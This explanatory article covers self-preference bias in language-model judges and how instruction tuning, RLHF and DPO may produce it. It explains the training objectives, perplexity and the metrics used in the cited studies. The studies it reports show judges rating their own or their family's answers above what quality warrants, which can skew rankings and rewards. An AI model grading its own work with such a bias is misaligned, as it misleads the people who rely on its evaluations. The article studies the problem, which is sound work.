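# How instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback can bias language models toward model-generated text

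## What are instruction tuning, RLHF and a bias toward model-generated text?

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two steps developers use to turn a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, into an assistant that answers requests. Researchers and companies also use these assistants as judges, asking them to score or compare texts. When a judge evaluates its own text, it tends to rate that text higher than others do.

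OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol clearly favoured its own answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026). Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, then each model ranked all eight answers to each question, in shuffled order and without being told which model wrote which. Sol ranked its own answer above a given rival's 89.5% of the time, which works out to an average place of about 1.7 out of eight. The other seven models ranked the same answers nearly three places lower, at about 4.7.

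The outside judges in that experiment are also models, and the physicians' review is unfinished. Correct answers to math problems provide a firmer reference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looked only at problems where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, picked its own answer in 86% of those cases when it had to judge without reasoning first.

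This is usually called self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than the output's quality warrants. Even the 86% overstates it somewhat, because a judge that cannot solve a problem will often pick another model's wrong answer too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the self-preference in four earlier experiments to that kind of poor judging.

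A judge is an ordinary model with a particular prompt. In the mathematics experiment, the prompt told the model to act as an impartial judge and reply with A, B, or T for a tie. Experimenters usually ask twice, swapping the order of the answers, because many judges are biased toward the answer in one position. A judge "prefers" an answer only in the sense that it puts more probability on that answer's letter than on the other's. This implies nothing about whether the model has a notion of itself.

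### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The open corpus Dolma holds three trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 85.3% of them come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Code, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia usually round out such collections, as Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, describes. People wrote most of this material, though recent web pages contain a growing share of model output. Training adjusts the model to make the following loss small:

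$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $p_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The value of $m_t$ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of tokens that count. In pretraining, every token counts. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on what the writers wrote.

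The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

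All the training that separates those two models is called post-training, and instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning) is normally its first stage. The data are pairs of a request and a good answer. The formula stays the same, but in most recipes $m_t$ is now 1 only for the tokens of the answer, so the model is trained to write the assistant's part and not the user's. Hired contractors wrote example answers for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe. But Alpaca and other open models of 2023 were trained on a limited number of human examples and a much larger set of model-generated ones, and synthetic answers have since become normal. A model at this stage may therefore be learning to imitate another model.

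The next stage needs comparisons. Developers have the tuned model, sometimes alongside others, write several answers to one request, and a person or another model marks which is better. Note who wrote the text: models wrote both candidates, even where the verdict is human. From these comparisons developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that answer $y_A$ beats answer $y_B$ on request $x$:

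$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r$ is the reward model's score, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Fitting adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned model, so any bias in that model could carry over into the scores.

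*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to a biased judge. It treats the judge's score as the answer's true quality plus a bias term, so the judge picks its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where $\delta$ is the real gap in quality and $b$ is the bias. If two answers are equally good and $b = 0.5$, the judge picks its own 62% of the time instead of 50%. Researchers can't observe $\delta$ directly, so they substitute a gold judgment, which is an outside verdict on which answer is better. In this study, the gold judgment came from three strong models, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test items. To find out whether post-training causes self-preference, researchers then need to test whether it raises $b$.

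In the reinforcement learning stage the model writes answers to a stock of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the parameters toward answers that scored well. The objective is:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y)\,\Big] \;-\; \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

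$D$ is the set of requests, $y$ is an answer the model has just written, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over both. The second term penalizes drift from $p_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen starting model, which is normally the instruction-tuned one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average of $\log\,[p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the answers the model now writes, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become four times as likely as it was at the start loses $0.1 \times \log 4$, or about 0.14 points of reward. Without this penalty, the model can drift toward odd texts that happen to score well, since the reward model only approximates what people want.

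Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from May 2023, has the same goal but takes fewer steps. The objective above has an exact solution, which lets developers train on the comparisons directly. The model learns to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, both measured against the starting model. DPO needs no separate reward model and no fresh answers during training, so the answers in the data can come from a different model, whereas in RLHF proper they come from the model being trained.

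A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), also trains on the model's own answers, but a program rewards them based on whether the calculation is correct or the code runs. The reward doesn't depend on writing quality, so a model can train extensively on its own text without any person or model judging whether it reads well.

The training text is mostly written by humans at first, then by models, and finally by the model being trained. The training signal also changes, from which text came next to which text is better. Both changes are reasons to suspect that post-training causes the bias, but they don't prove it. Lambert holds that lighter post-training mostly draws out and amplifies behaviour the base model already has. If so, it may strengthen a bias that pretraining created.

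### Perplexity and entropy

Attempts to explain self-preference often use two quantities. One is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, so lower perplexity means more familiar text. It equals $e$ raised to the loss $L$ above. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. This means that on average the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

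Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are, regardless of which token actually follows. It is calculated as $-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$ over all candidate tokens $w$. Four candidates at 25% each give an entropy of 1.39, while one candidate at 97% and three at 1% each give 0.17. When perplexity is computed on text freely sampled from the model itself, its log equals, on average, the model's entropy per token. A model that concentrates its probability on a few tokens therefore also assigns low perplexity to its own output.

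In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability judges from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) assigned to text from their own and other families. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from a judge's own family and −1.38 for text from other families (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When the researchers added log-probability to their statistical model, the effect of shared family shrank by 61%, which fits the idea that judges favour predictable text but does not prove it.

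### Three preferences that look alike

"Bias toward model-generated text" can mean at least three things. A judge may favour its own output, which is self-preference in the strict sense. It may favour the output of related models, such as a smaller sibling or a model trained on its answers. Or it may favour text by any language model over comparable text by people. One rough way to separate these is to split the bias term $b$ into three corresponding parts and check which ones affect a given comparison. All three affect a comparison between the judge's own answer and a human's. Only the first two affect a comparison between the judge's own answer and an unrelated model's. Comparing a sibling's answer with an unrelated model's isolates the second part, and comparing an unrelated model's answer with a human's isolates the third.

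Much of the literature has measured models' bias toward their own text together with their bias toward model-generated text in general. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare news summaries. All three favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was human-written. The two biases combined could explain this result, but so could weaker human summaries. The study's human raters compared only the models' summaries with one another, so their ratings don't show whether the human summaries were weaker.

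Better-controlled experiments show that a model's preference for its own output and its preference for its family's output can occur separately. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, no judge saw its own output, yet candidates received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of their own family than from other judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in models grading answers on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with a checklist for each. After adjusting for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, and scored GPT-oss-120B, another model from the same company, 1.5 points lower than the panel did.

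A training cause could easily produce one of these without the others:

- Reinforcement learning works on one model's own answers and rewards the habits that one reward model happens to like. If the judge picks up a taste for those habits, it would favour itself, and a sibling with a different reward model might gain nothing.
- Shared pretraining data, or instruction data from one common teacher, would make a whole group of models familiar to each other. The group need not stop at a company's door, and where pretraining is the source, post-training is not needed at all.
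- Raters at every company may reward the same things, such as fuller answers, headings and lists. Every assistant would then favour assistant-like prose over most human writing while having no favourite among assistants.

A finding about one of them is therefore weak evidence about the other two. For example, GPT-5 could overrate its own text without marking down a human author.

### Where the judges work

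Model judges now do much of the grading because human review of thousands of answers is slow and expensive. Even small biases matter in this grading. The 6.7-point family effect is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of assistants, in the snapshot that Awuni and colleagues used. In medicine, a biased judge could help an inferior model into clinical use. Organisations also use models to screen documents such as job applications. The harmful bias there is the preference for model-written over human text, because it disadvantages people who write without a model's help.

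Judges also label the comparisons used to train reward models, and in some newer recipes their checklist verdicts serve directly as the reward. A judge that favours its own style would then push the next model toward that style, whether or not the answers improve. Pombal and colleagues expect this to make training degenerate faster, but they leave testing it to future work.

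## How can bias be told apart from a fair preference for better answers?

A judge that keeps picking its own answer may simply have written the best one. In the medical experiment by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a rival's 99.4% of the time, the highest rate of any model. But the panel largely agreed, putting Opus first in 69.3% of all rankings. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer to a rival's only 18.8% of the time, and the panel ranked its answers worst on average. Win rates alone would make Opus look extremely biased and Qwen look inclined to underrate its own answers.

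Comparing how different judges rank the same answer gives a different result. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues took the average rank from the seven outside judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answers 0.32 positions higher than the outside judges did, so it overrated them even though it rarely put them near the top. Opus placed its own 0.97 positions higher, and the average for all eight models was 1.22. The possible difference is smaller for models that the outside judges already rank highly. They put Opus at about second place, so 0.97 is close to its maximum.

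Comparisons between model families can go wrong in the same way. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, each comparison split one point of support between two answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620 on average and other families' answers 0.460, which looks like strong favouritism. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, which looks like none at all. However, Qwen wrote the strongest answers in the panel and Yi the weakest. Judges from the other families gave Qwen's answers 0.544 and Yi's 0.421, so both families got the same lift of 7.6 points from their own judge. (Researchers can estimate an own-model premium by a similar subtraction, applied to a judge's own text.)

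Comparing judges in this way assumes that the outside judges are right on average. If one model detects errors that the rest of the panel misses, and avoids them in its own answers, it will correctly rank those answers higher than the panel does. Ruling this out requires a reference more reliable than the panel.

### Gold judgments

Chen, Wang and colleagues took their reference from the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which come from different families than the models under test. Their DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is the rate at which a judge picks its own answer minus the rate at which the gold judges pick that answer:

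$$\text{DBG} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{gold}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta_x + b)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta_x)\big]$$

Here $\delta_x$ is the quality gap on request $x$ and $b$ is the bias, as before. A positive score means the judge overrates itself.

On 500 requests from AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answer to that of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time. The gold judges chose Qwen's answer 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points and, if anything, it underrated itself. Llama chose Qwen's answer 50.0% of the time on the same pairs, so comparing only the two models' judgments would have suggested mild self-preference by Qwen.

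A judge's DBG score depends on how good its answer is relative to its opponent's, as well as on its bias. The earlier example, with $b = 0.5$ and two equally good answers, gives a score of 12 points. If the judge's answer is better by $\delta = 2$, the same bias raises the rate at which it picks its own answer only from 88% to 92%, which gives a score of 4 points. Two judges' scores are therefore comparable only if their answers were about equally strong relative to their opponents'.

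Small scores are also hard to separate from errors in the gold judgments. In the 100-item check against human annotators, people preferred the larger of two Llama models 63 times and the gold judges preferred it 66 times. That three-point gap is larger than the 2.1-point DBG score of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The score can also miss bias caused by post-training. The gold judges are themselves assistants, so if post-training makes every assistant favor features such as headings and lists, that preference enters both terms of the formula and mostly cancels out.

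### Tasks with checkable answers

Answer keys and test programs can check whether an answer is correct without relying on a judge's preferences. Chen, Wei and colleagues used them for math problems from MATH500, multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, and short programming exercises from MBPP+. Eleven instruction-tuned judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. If a judge picked a different answer when the order was swapped, the researchers recorded a tie.

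To separate justified from harmful self-preference, the researchers kept the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and calculated two rates:

$$\text{justified share} = P(\text{own answer correct} \mid \text{judge picks own answer})$$

$$\text{harmful rate} = P(\text{judge picks own answer} \mid \text{own answer wrong})$$

Qwen2.5-72B had a justified share of 96.6% on MATH500, meaning that when it chose its own answer, it was almost always right. Its harmful rate was 86%, as reported in the previous section, but that rate covers only the pairs in which its own answer was wrong. For example, if a judge's answer is the correct one in 960 of 1,000 pairs, and it picks itself in 95% of those and 86% of the other 40, it chooses itself 946 times and is right in 912 of them, or 96%. A strong model can therefore have a high harmful rate and still do little damage to a ranking, because its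 own answer is seldom wrong.

Models that were better at solving the problems chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tasks. They also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. Most of the strong models' raw self-preference was therefore justified. But the rate of harmful self-preference also rose with ability, clearly on MATH500 and MMLU and more weakly on MBPP+. Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence in stronger models.

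That reading calls for caution because the harmful rate gives each opponent equal weight. A weak opponent that solved only a handful of problems that the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, did not counts as much as GPT-4o. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment, the probability that Qwen2.5-72B assigned to its own wrong answers averaged 99.6% against Mistral-7B and 21.2% against Mistral-Small, with 20 wrong answers in all.

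The other problem is selection, since the harmful rate includes only problems the judge failed to solve. If the judge made an algebra mistake, it may repeat that mistake when checking the two solutions and so favour any answer that contains it, no matter who wrote it. An answer key shows which answer is right, but not whether authorship influenced a wrong verdict.

### When the judge cannot tell which answer is better

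Take a judge that flips a coin. It picks its own answer 50% of the time. If its answers deserve to win 10% of the time, its DBG score is 40 points, although a coin has no preferences. Roytburg and colleagues split the score in a way that shows where the 40 points come from:

$$\text{DBG} = (1-a)\,h \;-\; a\,(1-l)$$

Here $a$ is the share of comparisons the judge's answer deserves to win, $h$ is the rate at which it picks itself when it deserves to lose, and $l$ is the rate at which it picks itself when it deserves to win. For the coin, $h$ and $l$ are both 0.5, so the score is $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The same coin would score 0 and appear fair if its answers deserved to win half the time, and would score −0.4 and appear biased against its own answers if they deserved to win 90% of the time.

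Chen, Wang and colleagues reported a DBG score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A judge choosing at random would get the same score if the small model's answers were actually better about 8% of the time, which is plausible against a model 140 times its size. They concluded that larger models are less biased, but their data would look much the same if larger models were just better at judging. The same doubt applies to their comparison of base and post-trained models, which also differ in how well they judge.

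The evaluator quality baseline, which Roytburg and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, removes this effect by taking the judge's own text out of the comparison. They start from a request where the judge's answer is worse than an opponent's. They then find a third model whose answer to the same request also loses to that opponent, and have the judge compare this stand-in with the opponent's answer. Self-preference is whatever extra probability the judge puts on its own losing answer:

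$$T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)\,\big]$$

Here, $s_J(x, A, B)$ is the probability that judge $J$ prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$. The judge's own answer is $o_J$, the opponent's is $o_R$, and the stand-in is $o_K$. The average covers only requests where both $o_J$ and $o_K$ lose to $o_R$. A judge that flips a coin gets $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, which is correct.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments with this control, covering nine datasets, 16 models and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, the judge's uncertainty explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the uncorrected method found. In 44% of the tests, the judge's excess preference for its own answers was zero or negative.

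The results for the six Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval show the effect of the correction. Each judge compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the figures are average probabilities for cases where the judge's own answer was worse.

| Judge | On its own losing answer | On another model's losing answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
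| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model chose the losing answer close to half the time, whoever had written it. The 32B model chose its own losing answers less than half as often as the smallest model chose its own, but about twice as often as it chose other models' losing answers. Bias seems to shrink as models grow if only the rates for their own losing answers are compared, but when other models' losing answers are used as a control, it appears only in the larger models.

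Some judges still showed a large excess. On AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-9B's apparent self-preference fell from 43.5% to 22.9 points, so about half of it remained. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 65.4% to 23.3 points. The excess also varied by task, remaining statistically significant for seven of the eleven judges on MMLU but only two on MATH500.

The 89.6% figure is an average of percentage reductions, so it doesn't mean that every judge keeps a tenth of its measured bias. Some reductions exceed 100% because the corrected value is negative. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, went from 18.7 to −12.6 points on MMLU, a reduction of 167%. In the average, such cases offset smaller reductions for judges like Gemma-2-9B.

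The control also depends on how well the stand-ins match. The judge's answer and the stand-in must both lose to the same opponent, but one might lose narrowly and the other badly. This hardly matters on multiple-choice questions, where results stayed similar when the researchers used only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. News summaries are harder to match. GPT-4 put 49.2% on its own losing summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, yet its corrected score was −17.8 points. I would not conclude from this that GPT-4 is biased against itself, because its stand-ins came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have been better summaries even though they lost.

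The control also matters when testing remedies, such as having judges reason before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges had lower harmful rates when they wrote out their reasoning first, and lower still when they were models trained to reason at length. But reasoning may help a judge spot mistakes in any answer, whether or not it reduces the judge's bias toward its own. Using the stand-ins, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning, and the Qwen judges tended to favour themselves more after it.

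Testing whether training causes the bias is difficult because post-training changes both a model's answers and its skill as a judge. The model's raw self-preference rate can therefore rise or fall between two checkpoints while the bias stays the same.

### Mixed results across models and tasks

Newer studies with similar controls find that the direction of the bias varies. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. They measured the rate at which a judge picked its own answer over an equally good one in both presentation orders, then subtracted the rate at which it picked a given answer in both orders when other models had written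 both answers.

Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three were near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of cases against a baseline of 43.4%, an excess of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a deficit of 22.9 points. Two DeepSeek models of the same size also differed, with an excess of 22.6 points for V3.2 and only 2.4 for the older V3-0324. Later training could explain the gap, but the two models also differ in architecture.

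To check that judges weren't choosing at random, Yang and colleagues gave each one 100 pairs of answers that differed in quality by at least 2.5 points. Seven of the 20 models picked the better answer less than 80% of the time, and some of them were near chance. Of the 13 that reached 80%, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three fell in between. Poor judging therefore can't explain all the variation in self-preference.

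Yang and colleagues intend their baseline to cancel general tastes in style, but it does not fully do so. It counts each outside pair twice, once with each answer as the target, so it equals half the rate at which the judge picks the same answer when the order changes. This corrects for position effects, but not for a judge that likes long answers and also writes them, or for answers that the two scoring models underrate.

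Pombal and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their rubric experiments, with different results. They measured how often a judge wrongly marked a requirement as met when a program had found that the answer failed it. The rate for the judge's own answers divided by the rate for unrelated models' answers is 1 if the judge has no self-preference. Sonnet's ratio was 1.78 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench but 0.98 on IFEval, which tests instructions such as avoiding commas. Only two of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1 on IFEval.

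On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, while Qwen3-235B's was 0.83. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly, so its error rate on other models' code, the ratio's denominator, was very low, which makes the ratio large. Its own failures are also bugs it had already missed once, whereas weaker models' failures include obvious ones. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 was not calculated by matching failures one for one.

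Self-preference can also disappear when there is no model-written text to judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, 30 times each. The models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly.

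After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the researchers still found an average excess of 0.18 points, but it came from two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Without those judges, the excess was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The near-zero excess fits the idea that wording carries much of the bias, since the models' selections differed here but the sentences did not. It could also mean that these judges have no bias on this task.

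Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. A model wrote a draft that broke an IFEval instruction, and the official checking program confirmed that the draft broke it and that an edit fixed it. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, with its draft in context. A model from another family judged the same edit in a fresh conversation.

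Across 85 drafts from four small or mid-sized models, the models rejected valid fixes to their own drafts 15.3% of the time, while outside models rejected them 20.4% of the time. The difference of −5.1 points has a confidence interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so there is no sign that models defended their own drafts. Rejection rates were between 14% and 18% for the models that wrote the drafts and between 9% and 44% for the outsiders, so the choice of outsider accounted for most of the differences between families. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. Adding a missing keyword also leaves little room for taste, unlike choosing between two essays.

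## How could instruction tuning make a model favour text like its own?

Some model judges still favour their own answers after researchers control for quality and poor judging. Instruction tuning could cause this by making a style familiar to the model, even if the model cannot tell which texts are its own. Training on example answers makes the model assign higher probability to text in their style. The model also writes in that style, so its own answers have low perplexity for it. If it gives higher scores to text with low perplexity, it will favour its own answers and any others that resemble them.

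This account replaces the bias term $b$ with something measurable:

$$b = \gamma\,\big[\log \mathrm{PPL}(y_{\text{other}}) - \log \mathrm{PPL}(y_{\text{own}})\big]$$

PPL is the judge's perplexity on an answer, and $\gamma$ is how strongly familiarity affects the verdict. Awuni and colleagues found a gap of 0.69 between text from other model families and text from the judge's own family. At $\gamma = 1$, a gap of that size would lead the judge to pick the more familiar of two equally good answers 67% of the time.

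Instruction tuning could increase the bias by widening the perplexity gap or by raising $\gamma$. Researchers have measured how tuning changes a model's style and narrows its output, and these measurements are relevant to the gap. The evidence that $\gamma$ is above zero is mostly correlational and comes from finished models, so the claim that tuning raises $\gamma$ is still an assumption.

### How tuning changes a model's style

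Training a model on example answers also makes similar text more probable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a model tuned on both the preferred and the rejected answers from a set of comparisons. Responses resembling either kind became more probable at the same time.

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the openings of human-written scientific abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9% respectively.

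A test that did not use detectors gave a consistent result. Starting from each word, the researchers looked for the longest run of words that also occurs in a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five domains, these runs were longest in the human continuations, shorter in the base models' and shortest in the post-trained models'. But the post-trained models were finished assistants, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of instruction tuning from the effects of later training stages.

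In many of these models, part of the new style corresponds to a single direction in the internal activations. Anand and colleagues averaged each model's activations while it wrote, before and after post-training, and subtracted one average from the other to find this direction. When they removed it from the post-trained model, Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 points in eight of eleven models. Removing random directions had no such effect. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two open models, the rate fell by less than six points, so not every training recipe produces a style that can be removed this way.

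Grammar also shifts after instruction tuning. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of British texts and scored the continuations on six dimensions of style, such as narrative versus non-narrative. Llama 3.1 405B Base stayed closest to the human authors. On average, its style shifted about as much as the two halves of the original texts differed from each other. Most assistants moved toward more informational prose with more explicit references. But the assistants were also told to continue in the same style for at least five thousand words, while the base models saw only the text, so the prompt may explain part of the difference. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a similar experiment by Reinhart and colleagues, in which instruction-tuned models used present participial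 clauses two to five times as often as people did, and Llama base models again came closer to human writing.

Each model also needs habits of its own for a judge to favour itself over other assistants. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, followed OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 through post-training and found that distinctive ways of opening, closing and formatting answers became pronounced during instruction tuning. They treat the base models only as a rough reference, because the base models needed worked examples in the prompt. Among 18 finished models, openings by two different models to the same question differed almost as much as openings from two answers drawn at random from all models and questions (0.324 against 0.357). Two openings by the same model differed by only 0.068.

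Tuning can remove a stylistic pattern as well as add one. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words in text from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and none in text from its tuned version. The rate for GPT-4.1 was 10.62.

A model's own text would usually have low perplexity for it even without a distinctive style. Let $p$ be the judge's distribution over answers to a request and $q$ another writer's. Then:

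$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\log p(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log p(y)] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + H(q) - H(p)$$

The left side is how much more surprising the other writer's answers are to the judge than the judge's own. $H$ is entropy, taken here over whole answers. The KL term is positive whenever the two distributions differ, so this gap is positive unless the other writer is considerably more predictable than the judge. This applies to base models too. Tuning can widen the gap by concentrating the model on fewer continuations, which lowers $H(p)$. If the other writer is human, tuning can also widen it by moving the model away from human text, which increases the KL term.

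*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the concentration in OLMo 2 using the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. On a story-writing task, instruction tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20.5% for DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. Instruction tuning therefore narrowed the output in both models, but DPO narrowed it more in the larger one.

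### Do judges favour familiar text?

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested the familiarity account on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to a question and vote for the better one. The judges were eight models from that dataset: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B, OASST-Pythia-12B, Dolly-v2-12B and StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B. Each judged the pairs in both orders.

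Their bias metric adapts equal opportunity, a fairness criterion that requires a classifier to identify positive cases equally often in two groups. Here the groups are the pairs in which people preferred the judge's answer and those in which they preferred the other one:

$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other})$$

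GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other answer (42.5%). The difference, 0.520, was the highest score of the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had clearly positive scores. The other five scores were close to zero, and three of them were slightly negative.

In one case where GPT-4 disagreed with a human voter, the user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user, while GPT-3.5-Turbo went straight to the list. The voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues say that the cases they examined often involved such differences in style rather than clear factual errors.

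However, voters' mistakes could account for much of GPT-4's score of 0.520. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. That would happen if its answer were better in 97% of pairs and voters picked the better answer 90% of the time. Most votes against GPT-4 would then be mistakes, and a judge that always picked the better answer would score 0.78. If voters were right 95% of the time, the same judge would score 0.37. GPT-4's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the votes are.

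To test the role of familiarity, the researchers computed each judge's perplexity on both answers and grouped the pairs by the difference. In each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose a given answer. They excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo because they could not obtain those models' perplexities. Most of the other six judges chose the lower-perplexity answer more often, and four of them (both Vicunas, Koala and OASST-Pythia) showed this tendency more strongly than the human voters. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which judged the same answers in an additional experiment, also followed perplexity more closely than people did.

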